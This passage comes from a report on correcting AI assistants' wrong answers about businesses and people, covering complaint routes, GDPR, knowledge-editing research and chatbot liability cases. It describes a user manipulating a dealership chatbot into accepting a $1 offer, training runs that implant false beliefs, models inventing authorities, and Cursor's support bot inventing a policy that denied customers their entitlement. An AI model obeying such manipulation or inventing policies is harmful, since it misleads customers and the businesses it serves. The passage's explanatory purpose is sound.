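Checking that a correction has worked is tedious for the same reasons. Asking four assistants one question in three wordings, five times per wording, produces 60 answers to read about a single fact. The results may be out of date a month later.

### Reporting an error to the developer

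Amanda Herrfort, who owns the Ontario bakery, typed her correction into Google's AI search because she found no formal way to report the error. Fernandez complains that Herrfort got no reference number or promised response time. AI Overviews, Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT have feedback buttons, but pressing one doesn't get a business either of these.

Her message or the press coverage may have fixed the answer about her bakery, or Google's system may have retrieved different pages that day. A business that reports an error and sees it disappear can rarely tell why.

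A user can report a ChatGPT answer to OpenAI by pressing the thumbs-down button under it, choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts, or by filling in a web form for content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable ones. The instructions set no deadline for a decision.

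Filtering can help with planted pages and scam phone numbers. It would not have helped Stefanina's, whose Facebook page was accurate but whose post Google's AI apparently repeated without the word "Wednesdays." A business could also misuse filtering by reporting a website as unreliable because it carries bad reviews. OpenAI has to decide who is right, usually without knowing anything about the business. It gives users only general advice, warning that search results and citations can be outdated or incorrect and telling them to open the source and check its date.

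Legal complaint forms suit damaging accusations better than ordinary mistakes. Wolf River Electric could complain that a false report of a lawsuit had defamed it. A clinic whose opening time is misstated by an hour usually has no such claim, even if the error drives away more patients. A legal complaint may also need a judge to get a result. Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that German publishers went to court in Munich after their notices to Google failed, and the court held Google liable for false AI Overviews.

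### Data-protection law

In the European Union, people have a stronger right to correction than businesses do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay," according to *The right to rectification* by Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission. The commission notes that the law balances this right against freedom of expression.

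The GDPR right to have data corrected belongs to living people. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details. If Alder Street Clinic were a company in Dublin, it couldn't use the GDPR to get a wrong price or phone number corrected.

A clinic's doctor might be able to get a wrong answer about herself corrected. The European Commission says EU data protection rules cover information about people in their professional activity, so she could object if a chatbot said she had retired or lost her license. Information about a one-person company can also count as personal data if it identifies the owner. A physiotherapist who trades alone under his own name might therefore be able to challenge even a wrong price, though this is less certain.

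To use the right against ChatGPT, the doctor would submit a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for links to the chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against the public interest. Her profession makes removal less likely, because OpenAI is more likely to keep information that helps people assess a professional's services. Clear evidence of an error helps her case, but OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts." A letter from the medical register would probably settle whether she has a license, but a disagreement about how she treated a patient would be much harder to resolve. If she succeeds, the change applies only to ChatGPT, so she has to contact Google and the others separately.

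According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, completed 98.6% of them at least in part, and took less than 72 hours on average. These figures don't show how often OpenAI fixes what ChatGPT tells people, because they don't separate false answers from other personal data, such as a misspelled name on an account, which is far easier to correct.

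Two complaints by noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, show what can happen when a correction request fails. The group filed the first with Austria's regulator on April 29, 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it couldn't correct it (Meyer, 2024). The regulator tried to broker a settlement in May and concluded in September that it didn't have sole authority over the case. The complaint reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending two years and five months after filing, according to the group's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*.

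The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). Noyb complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025 and asked it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland took the lead on the case in June and was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

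ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer before noyb complained, because OpenAI had added web search and ChatGPT now looked people up when someone asked who they were. This general change to the product had helped Holmen more than any regulator had. In a reply quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version and that search had improved accuracy.

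The legal position isn't settled either. Jansen's article argues that a made-up statement about a person can count as personal data if it appears factual rather than fictional. A confident statement that a doctor has lost her license should meet that test. Regulators' penalties may also be overturned in court. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

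Even a successful request may not correct the answer. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, people can ask for "a correction or removal" when ChatGPT is wrong about them. But noyb says that in the date-of-birth case, OpenAI told the group it could only block the information in response to certain prompts, which left the false date in the system. A block might satisfy a private person whom nobody has reason to look up, but it is a poor remedy for a doctor who wants patients to get the right answer when they ask about her.

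## Can a developer change one fact inside a model?

OpenAI said it could only block the false date of birth, but researchers have been changing single facts inside language models for several years. Their edits often work for the exact question they prepared for but fail when someone rewords it, asks about a consequence of the fact, or disputes the answer. The edits can also make the model's answers about other organizations less accurate. To correct a wrong clinic price, a developer will usually do better to leave the model unchanged and supply the right price when someone asks.

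### When does a model hold a false belief?

Suppose a developer turns off an assistant's search and asks it several times what a first visit to Alder Street Clinic costs. If the assistant answers $70 every time, the model has probably stored that wrong price. If it answers $60, then $85, then $70, it has no particular price stored and is guessing, so the developer would be adding a fact instead of replacing one. Guessing is probably the more common case for small clinics, since they rarely appear in training text.

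Researchers say that a model believes something when it behaves as though it were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deep a belief goes by checking whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. Studies of knowledge editing use simpler tests. If a developer had changed the clinic's price from $70 to $90, they might look like this:

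| Test | Question | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What does a first visit to Alder Street Clinic cost?" | $90 |
| Rephrased | "How much will I pay the first time I go to Alder Street?" | $90 |
| Implied fact | "Will $80 cover a first visit there?" | No |
| Similar organization | "What does a first visit to Alder Creek Clinic cost?" | Same as before the edit |

### How ROME rewrites a fact

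The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, retrieves facts. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every piece of the text. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL normally continues with "Seattle". The researchers scrambled the numbers for "The Space Needle", then restored the originals for one piece of text at one layer at a time to see which of them brought back "Seattle".

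Across 1,000 facts, scrambling cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle layer's numbers at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

ROME treats part of one such layer as a lookup table. A weight matrix W takes a key k, which is a vector representing the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, a vector carrying what the model recalls about that subject. To make the layer return a new value v∗ for the subject's key k∗, ROME replaces W with

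Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

Wk∗ is what the layer returns now, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the correction it needs. C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are those keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from common keys. In the fraction, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the top is a matrix the same shape as W. The bottom is a single number that scales the change so that the new matrix returns exactly v∗ for k∗.

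ROME computes k∗ by putting various short, random pieces of text before the subject's name and averaging the layer's keys for the name. It searches for a vector v∗ that makes the model give the new answer but barely changes how the model completes a phrase such as "Alder Street Clinic is a".

Here is a two-dimensional example in which C is the identity matrix. Imagine that the first number in a value is a price in tens of dollars. (Real keys and values have thousands of entries, and none is this easy to read.) Let

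W = [3 1; 1 2], k∗ = (2, 1), v∗ = (9, 4),

with a semicolon between the rows of the matrix. The layer currently returns Wk∗ = (7, 4), or $70 for Alder Street. The correction is (9, 4) − (7, 4) = (2, 0). With C as the identity, C⁻¹k∗ is just k∗, and the bottom of the fraction is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The change is therefore

(2, 0)(2, 1)ᵀ / 5 = [0.8 0.4; 0 0],

and the new matrix, [3.8 1.4; 1 2], returns (9, 4), or $90.

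Suppose Alder Creek Clinic has the key (1, 2), which points in a fairly similar direction to Alder Street's. The old matrix returned (5, 5) for it, or $50, and the new one returns (6.6, 5), or $66, so the edit has also changed a price that nobody meant to change. It doesn't affect the $10 card fee of a city library whose key, (1, −2), is at right angles to Alder Street's.

C can limit this damage. If most of the layer's keys were like Alder Creek's, C⁻¹k∗ would point almost at right angles to them, along (2, −1), and Alder Creek would keep its $50 price. But the same change would raise the library's fee from $10 to about $37, because two dimensions are too few to protect both. A real layer has far more dimensions, but it also holds far more facts that need protecting.

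In the original tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer likelier than the old one for 100% of direct questions and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For questions about similar subjects, the right answer was the likelier one 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. When ROME was used to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie as a physician but still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. With two rival methods, the same edit also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

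Meng and colleagues presented ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying models, and warned that its edits work in only one direction. If a developer changed a model's answer to "Who runs Alder Street Clinic?", its answer to "Which clinic does Dr. Lee run?" might stay the same.

### Realistic questions

Those scores compare the probabilities of two answers, which is easier than getting a model to write the right one. Many later studies also made the test easier by feeding the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it went along and stopping it once it had written as many words as that answer. If the answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model would be given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it had to predict "Röntgen".

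Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models write their own answers to questions they had previously got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier work had reported. ROME did better, at 58.5%. Some answers began correctly and then went wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", a mistake that the older tests would have cut off.

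*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter rule: an edit succeeds only if the output contains the new answer and not the old one. This is a sensible standard for prices, because a patient who reads "$90, although a first visit costs $70" hasn't received a usable correction.

### Implied facts

*LyapLock* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the owner of Beats Music from Google to Apple. After such an edit, a model should also answer differently when asked where the owner of Beats Music has its headquarters. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the model has to recall the owner and then a fact about the owner.

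Edited models often fail to answer questions that require combining the new fact with another. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model edited with ROME answered 16.1% of these two-hop questions correctly. Copying the edit into six layers raised this to 31.6%, but the score for leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The extra copies made the new fact so dominant that it displaced others.

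In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a similar gap after fine-tuning (further training on selected text). Three models repeated their new facts 97% to 100% of the time, but without writing out their reasoning, they correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions about those facts. They answered about half of such questions correctly when the facts were ones they had learned before fine-tuning.

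Shi traced the problem to the layers that fine-tuning changes. These are mostly the later layers, close to the output, so the model can answer "Apple" while its middle layers still represent Google as the owner of Beats Music. The model relies on those middle layers to answer the second part of a question. When Shi replaced the middle-layer numbers with those for the right entity, accuracy on one model rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%.

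Shi's own training method, which targets those layers, answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions. It also preserved 46% to 66% of the models' previously correct answers about similar subjects, compared with only 26% to 42% for ordinary fine-tuning. That is a large improvement, but it would still be alarming if correcting one clinic's price spoiled a third or more of the model's correct answers about other clinics.

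An edit can also disturb other facts about the same organization. Correcting a clinic's price, for example, might cause the assistant to give the wrong phone number. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. With AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to make changes only at right angles to knowledge it should preserve, the model correctly answered about 60% of questions on the subject's other facts. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME, it correctly answered 22%.

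### Thousands of edits

A developer that accepted corrections from businesses would need to make many of them. In 2024, OpenAI received tens of thousands of requests to correct personal data, and those requests did not cover prices or opening hours.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested editing at about that scale. They collected 506,035 question-and-answer pairs from five months of changes to the Wikidata database. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. A method built for long sequences of edits worked for longer, but within 10,000 updates the edited model was no more accurate than the unedited one.

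*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* offers an explanation. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's internal numbers vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure how badly an edit disturbs a direction by

R = √n |c| / σ,

where c is how far the edit pushes the numbers in that direction, and σ/√n is their typical size there across n sample texts. If the typical size is 0.001 and an edit adds 0.002, then R = 2, and a tiny edit has overwhelmed the normal signal. If 1,000 edits all pushed the same way, R would be 1,000 times as large as after one. Real edits partly cancel, but they can also change which directions are fragile. Larger disturbances went with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, though not clearly for AlphaEdit.

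AlphaEdit also held up better in their tests. After a long series of edits to Llama 3.1, the edited model correctly answered 69% of direct questions and 56% of rephrased ones. It scored only 8% on unrelated facts, though this may partly reflect a hard test. Another model scored 15.5% on unrelated facts before any edits, and AlphaEdit roughly halved that.

Newer methods handle many more edits. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) attaches a separate memory to one layer and reports stable performance, above 0.93 on a scale of 0 to 1, after 50,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) also uses a separate memory and retains its advantage over other methods through 5,000 edits. *UltraEdit* (2025), which changes the model's own weights, claims stable performance through two million edits but concedes that the edited model was not fully evaluated at that scale. It also did poorly in a different kind of test.

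### Pushback and conflicting pages

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model and then asked it multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and the new answer. They repeated the questions with a passage that supported one answer or the other. The table shows how often the model chose the new answer.

| Model | No passage | Passage supporting old answer | Passage supporting new answer |
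|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

Two of the three methods barely improved on the unedited model. AlphaEdit worked well until the model read a passage supporting the old answer, and then it did worse than no edit. If a developer edited the clinic's price to $90 and an assistant with search then retrieved an old directory listing $70, the patient would probably still read $70. The unedited model did better with a correct passage than any edited model did without one.

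Changing a fact more than once causes further trouble. Gu and colleagues edited facts to one answer, then to a second, then back to the first. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the first answer 79.4% of the time after the first edit but 56.8% after the return edit. This is a drawback for correcting clinic prices, which change often.

Edits also weaken when a user argues. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers edited models' accounts of public figures' political positions, then had a user object that everyone knew otherwise. The edits weakened with each turn. A patient might raise a similar objection by writing, "Are you sure? My sister paid $70."

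Edits to reasoning models can fail in another way. Ren and colleagues describe edited models that could produce the right next word but then returned to the outdated fact in their written reasoning, or invented an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

### Training on corrected documents

Fine-tuning works better when the model is trained on many varied documents that treat the new fact as true. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents around a false claim. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions such as mixing in ordinary pages, the model tended to mention the false claim in answers to unrelated questions.

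The trained models used plausible implanted claims in coding tasks and rough calculations, and mostly kept to them through a four-turn debate with another model. Some tried to persuade their opponent. AlphaEdit did poorly on all of these tests. Claims that contradicted basic science were harder to implant, but a $90 first visit is plausible, so a clinic's price should be among the easier facts to change.

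However, writing 40,000 documents to correct one price would be excessive, and the training can have side effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained this way on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. A developer who corrected a clinic's price this way could therefore make the model more likely to treat nonexistent clinics as real. Training on true corrections may do less harm, but they didn't test that.

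Training on many corrections at once is more practical. In Thede and colleagues' test, simple fine-tuning worked fairly well for the first 100,000 updates and then declined. Blending each newly trained version with the earlier one kept performance steadier through all of the roughly 500,000 updates and beat the specialized editing methods. Retrieval did better than all of these methods.

### Unlearning

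Unlearning means training a model so that it no longer produces particular information. It makes most sense for a claim with no correct replacement, such as ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If a model gives a price as $70 when the correct price is $90, unlearning can remove the wrong figure but doesn't teach the right one. Unless the model is also trained to decline to answer, it may produce another wrong price.

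It is also hard to draw a boundary around what a model should forget. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that unlearning damaged other knowledge too. The damage faded with distance from the forgotten material but extended beyond the subject area. For Alder Street Clinic, the nearest material would be its own services and other clinics' prices. Su also found that a developer can partly predict the damage by comparing what the model should forget with what it should keep. That could help a developer reject a risky request or find another way to meet it.

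### Filters, notes and the next training run

A filter is separate software that checks a question or a draft answer and blocks or replaces it. It can work within hours and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. But a filter that blocks "$70" near the name of Alder Street Clinic would miss "seventy dollars" and might also remove the correct price of a $70 blood test. Blocking every price for the clinic would be more reliable, but patients would get no price at all. If Google had filtered out questions about Anna Mae's closing, it would have protected the Ontario bakery but also kept customers of the Illinois bakery from learning that theirs was closing.

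Filters are therefore better suited to serious accusations than to prices. For Holmen, no answer was far better than the one ChatGPT gave.

A developer can also add a note to the system's instructions, the text a model receives before the user's question. Alder Street Clinic could add "A first visit costs $90" to its own chatbot's instructions in a minute. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models used such notes in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. However, those notes were false, and the models often had good reason to reject them. A model with little information about the clinic's price has much less reason to reject a true note about it.

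Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary model accepted a fact from its instructions, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. They counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A patient would be better off with the mention, because she would know that the price came from somewhere she can check. They also trained a model on 10,000 facts so that it would accept new ones from its instructions, and it did so for 86% of simple questions. But it sometimes invented authorities to support what it had been told, which is undesirable in an assistant that answers questions about real businesses.

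Putting every note into every conversation doesn't scale for a general assistant. Twenty words for each of 100,000 businesses would put two million words in front of every question. The developer would have to store the notes separately and fetch only the relevant one, which is retrieval again. Ren and colleagues tested a simple retrieval system on a reasoning model. After a long series of updates, it correctly answered 90% of direct questions, 90% of rephrased ones and 45% of those about implied facts, compared with 46%, 35% and 8% for AlphaEdit. However, Thede and colleagues found that retrieval could take up to twice as long to answer, and that their system found both facts needed for a two-hop question only 10% of the time.

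The last option is to wait for the next training run, which costs the developer nothing extra. Thede and colleagues treated five months as a typical gap between major versions of a model in 2024, and the clinic may have changed its price again by then. The new model also has to learn the price from its training text. Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when sources conflict, models favor the claim that appears more often or seems to come from a more trustworthy source. If ten directories still list $70 and only the clinic's website lists $90, retraining could reinforce the error. People who have downloaded an older model can also keep running it with the old price.

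It isn't clear whether any developer has, at an organization's request, edited a fact in a model already in public use. None of the remedies that OpenAI has described for ChatGPT requires rewriting a stored fact, and outsiders can rarely tell why an answer changed.

Most of the editing experiments also used small models that anyone can download, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Edits to a much larger model might be cleaner, or might do damage that is harder to find. Either way, to change one clinic's price safely, a developer would have to test thousands of answers about other organizations.

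## When is an organization bound by its own chatbot?

An organization will often have to compensate a customer who lost money by believing its chatbot, but it doesn't have to keep every promise the chatbot makes. A business can usually get out of an offer that the customer knew was a mistake, and a government office may be legally unable to do what its chatbot said it would.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

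The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people traveling after a death in the immediate family.

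The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it didn't accept requests after travel.

Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying for it afterward. Moffatt applied on November 17 and spent the next few months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

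Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they then rely on. Moffatt had to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to prove | Why Rivers found it proved |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
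| Air Canada was negligent | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer couldn't know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In the decision, Rivers wrote that this amounted to saying the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press account, attributes the position Rivers described to the airline itself. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a person had written the answer, since companies are ordinarily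 responsible for what their sales staff tell customers.

Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Air Canada offered no evidence of that fare, so he accepted $380 each way and added taxes and fees. He awarded $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. His arithmetic contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favor. By the decision's figures, the tickets cost $1,640.36 and the reduced fares would have cost $969.48, so the damages should have been $670.88.

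Moffatt used the airline's chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been giving answers that a person had written in advance. PYMNTS presents the case as one of an AI inventing a policy, but the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers's reasoning applies to either kind of chatbot, because he held that it makes no difference whether wrong information comes from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

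### How far the ruling reaches

Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Moffatt could enforce the order through British Columbia's Provincial Court, but the decision doesn't bind judges in other cases, even in the same province.

Air Canada also defended itself poorly. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline claimed protection under its tariff, which sets out its terms for passengers, but never gave Rivers the relevant part. He therefore didn't decide whether a well-drafted clause could have changed the result. A company that brought its contract and evidence of how it tested its chatbot would have a better chance.

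Lawyers elsewhere still treat the case as a guide. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that it isn't binding in South Africa, where no reported case has tested the question. They add that local courts could well reason the same way. South African law already covers negligent misrepresentation and prohibits misleading statements to consumers.

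English law could be harder on a business than Rivers was. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a business's false statement leads a customer into a contract with it, the business has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. That is difficult when nobody at the business saw the answer before the customer did. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of their contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false statements about things such as price if they are likely to affect a consumer's decision. These laws apply to traders' statements generally, and it's hard to see why a chatbot's would be exempt.

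### Cursor's invented policy

Many chatbot errors never reach a court because the company corrects them. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from a chatbot called "Sam" saying that each subscription was meant for a single device. Cursor had no such policy. Other users saw the reply online, and some said they were canceling their subscriptions.

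Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, wrote on Reddit that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. He apologized, said the company had refunded the user who received the reply, and promised to label AI-written answers to support emails. The logouts came from a fault in a change meant to improve security.

Cursor's chatbot, Sam, denied customers something they were entitled to, whereas Air Canada's offered something the airline didn't provide. A customer who bought a second subscription because of Sam's answer would have a fairly simple claim for its price, but one who just stopped using a second computer would struggle to value the loss. Customers are also less likely to discover a mistaken denial, since a user who believed Sam had no reason to ask for anything.

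### New York City's proposed rule

New York City wants to regulate customer service chatbots before disputes arise. On October 20, 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for companies that do business in the city and automate all or "substantially all" of the communication in a customer service system. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that these companies would have to disclose the automation and avoid repeatedly giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information.

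Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes New York City's draft rule as requiring businesses to connect customers quickly to a person when a chatbot can't help. The draft seems less strict than that. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the city would presume that a business with no route to a person was breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise. If no employee was available or the wait was too long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback within a stated time. The rule would also cover phone menus.

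The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Brinsa says violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said the starting date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then get time to adapt.

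One wrong price probably wouldn't violate the rule's clause on incorrect information, which concerns companies that mislead customers "repeatedly and unreasonably", in Brinsa's paraphrase. Under another clause, which might matter more for such errors, using or relying on a technology is no defense to a violation of any law the department enforces. City law already prohibits deceptive trade practices, so a New York clinic whose chatbot quoted a false price couldn't defend itself by blaming the software. The department and two other city agencies had taken the same position in a joint statement in September.

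Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. These figures could help identify a chatbot that leaves customers returning with the same problem, but they would be less useful for finding wrong answers, because a conversation could count as resolved when a patient believes a false price and leaves satisfied.

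The proposal is unusual in the United States. Sundaram cites the Future of Privacy Forum's count of more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states. The laws that states have passed mostly address safety, especially for children, or require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Few if any focus on customer service.

### Disclaimers and correct pages

The *Moffatt* decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. A disclaimer mainly affects whether the customer's reliance was reasonable. A general warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" probably does little, because heeding it means double-checking one part of a website against another, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to do that.

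A specific warning protects both the organization and the customer better than a blanket disclaimer. Suppose Alder Street Clinic's chatbot says, "A first visit costs $70, but our prices change in January, so please confirm before you come." A patient who reads this is more likely to call first, and if she arrives in February without confirming, she has a weak claim. A clause that denies all responsibility for what the chatbot says would be harder to defend, because the company would have to argue that no sensible customer would believe a chatbot it offers as customer service. This is particularly true in countries where courts can strike out unfair consumer terms.

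Air Canada argued that its chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy in the same answer that got the policy wrong. This defense failed because the airline couldn't explain why a customer should trust the page more than the chatbot. It might have succeeded if the chatbot had said only that bereavement fares existed and linked to the page for the conditions, because Moffatt would then have had no false answer to rely on. A customer who had read the correct page before buying would also struggle to show that she believed the chatbot.

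### When does a mistaken offer make a contract?

Misrepresentation law compensates a customer for what she lost by believing a false statement, while contract law generally entitles her to what the business promised. Suppose a clinic's chatbot quotes $70 for a visit, and the patient arrives to find that the price is $90. If she goes home, her loss is the bus fare and a morning's wages, which could be more than the $20 difference. If she has a contract for a $70 visit, she can insist on that price or claim the extra cost of a visit elsewhere.

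A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts usually treat an advertised price as an invitation for customers to make an offer, which the business can still refuse. A chatbot's answer about prices is much like an advertisement. But if the chatbot takes a booking, states the total and confirms it, the company may have a contract with the customer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, provides that a person can form a contract with an automated system even if nobody at the company knew about it.

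A chatbot's agreement doesn't always bind the organization that runs it. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed. The dealership didn't sell him the car, and no court considered the dispute. If he had sued, he would almost certainly have lost, because he had told the chatbot what to say and knew that no dealer would sell a new Tahoe for $1.

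Courts dealt with similar mistakes long before chatbots. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore retailer listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, most in the middle of the night. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that there was no valid contract because the buyers knew the price was an error.

A business can sometimes cancel a contract over a mistaken price even when the customer didn't know about the mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a California dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. A buyer who didn't know about the error tried to pay the advertised price. The California Supreme Court found that there was a contract but let the dealer cancel it, because selling the car for 32% less than intended would have been too unfair to the dealer.

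A business whose chatbot misquotes a price can cite that case, but the comparison isn't perfect. The dealer had made an honest clerical error, and US courts are less willing to help a business that accepted the risk of a mistake. A customer could argue that a company accepts this risk when it lets a chatbot quote prices without checking them. The argument should be stronger if the company already knew its chatbot got prices wrong.

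The table applies these rules to invented cases at Alder Street Clinic, where the correct price is $90. The results are likely but not certain, and they vary by country.

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes $70, and the receptionist corrects it before the visit | No contract at $70, but perhaps a claim for the wasted trip |
| The chatbot books the visit and confirms a total of $70 | Probably a contract at $70 |
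| The chatbot quotes $70, and nobody mentions $90 until after the visit | A strong claim to pay only $70 |
| The patient talks the chatbot into offering a visit for one cent | No contract |

The clinic would have a harder time getting out of the $20 error than the one-cent offer because $70 is a believable price. The patient has no reason to suspect a mistake, and charging $20 less won't ruin the clinic. An embarrassing chatbot answer may therefore cost an organization less in court than a believable one.

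Software on the customer's side makes it harder to say who knew about a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known or believed. He hadn't been trying to exploit such an error, so the court held that the exchange was wrong to reverse the trades. A shopper whose AI agent accepts a chatbot's mistaken price might make a similar argument, though a judge could take a different view if the shopper had told the agent to look for pricing errors.

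### Public bodies

Air Canada could have given Moffatt the discount as soon as the error was discovered, but government officials can't change the law by misstating it.

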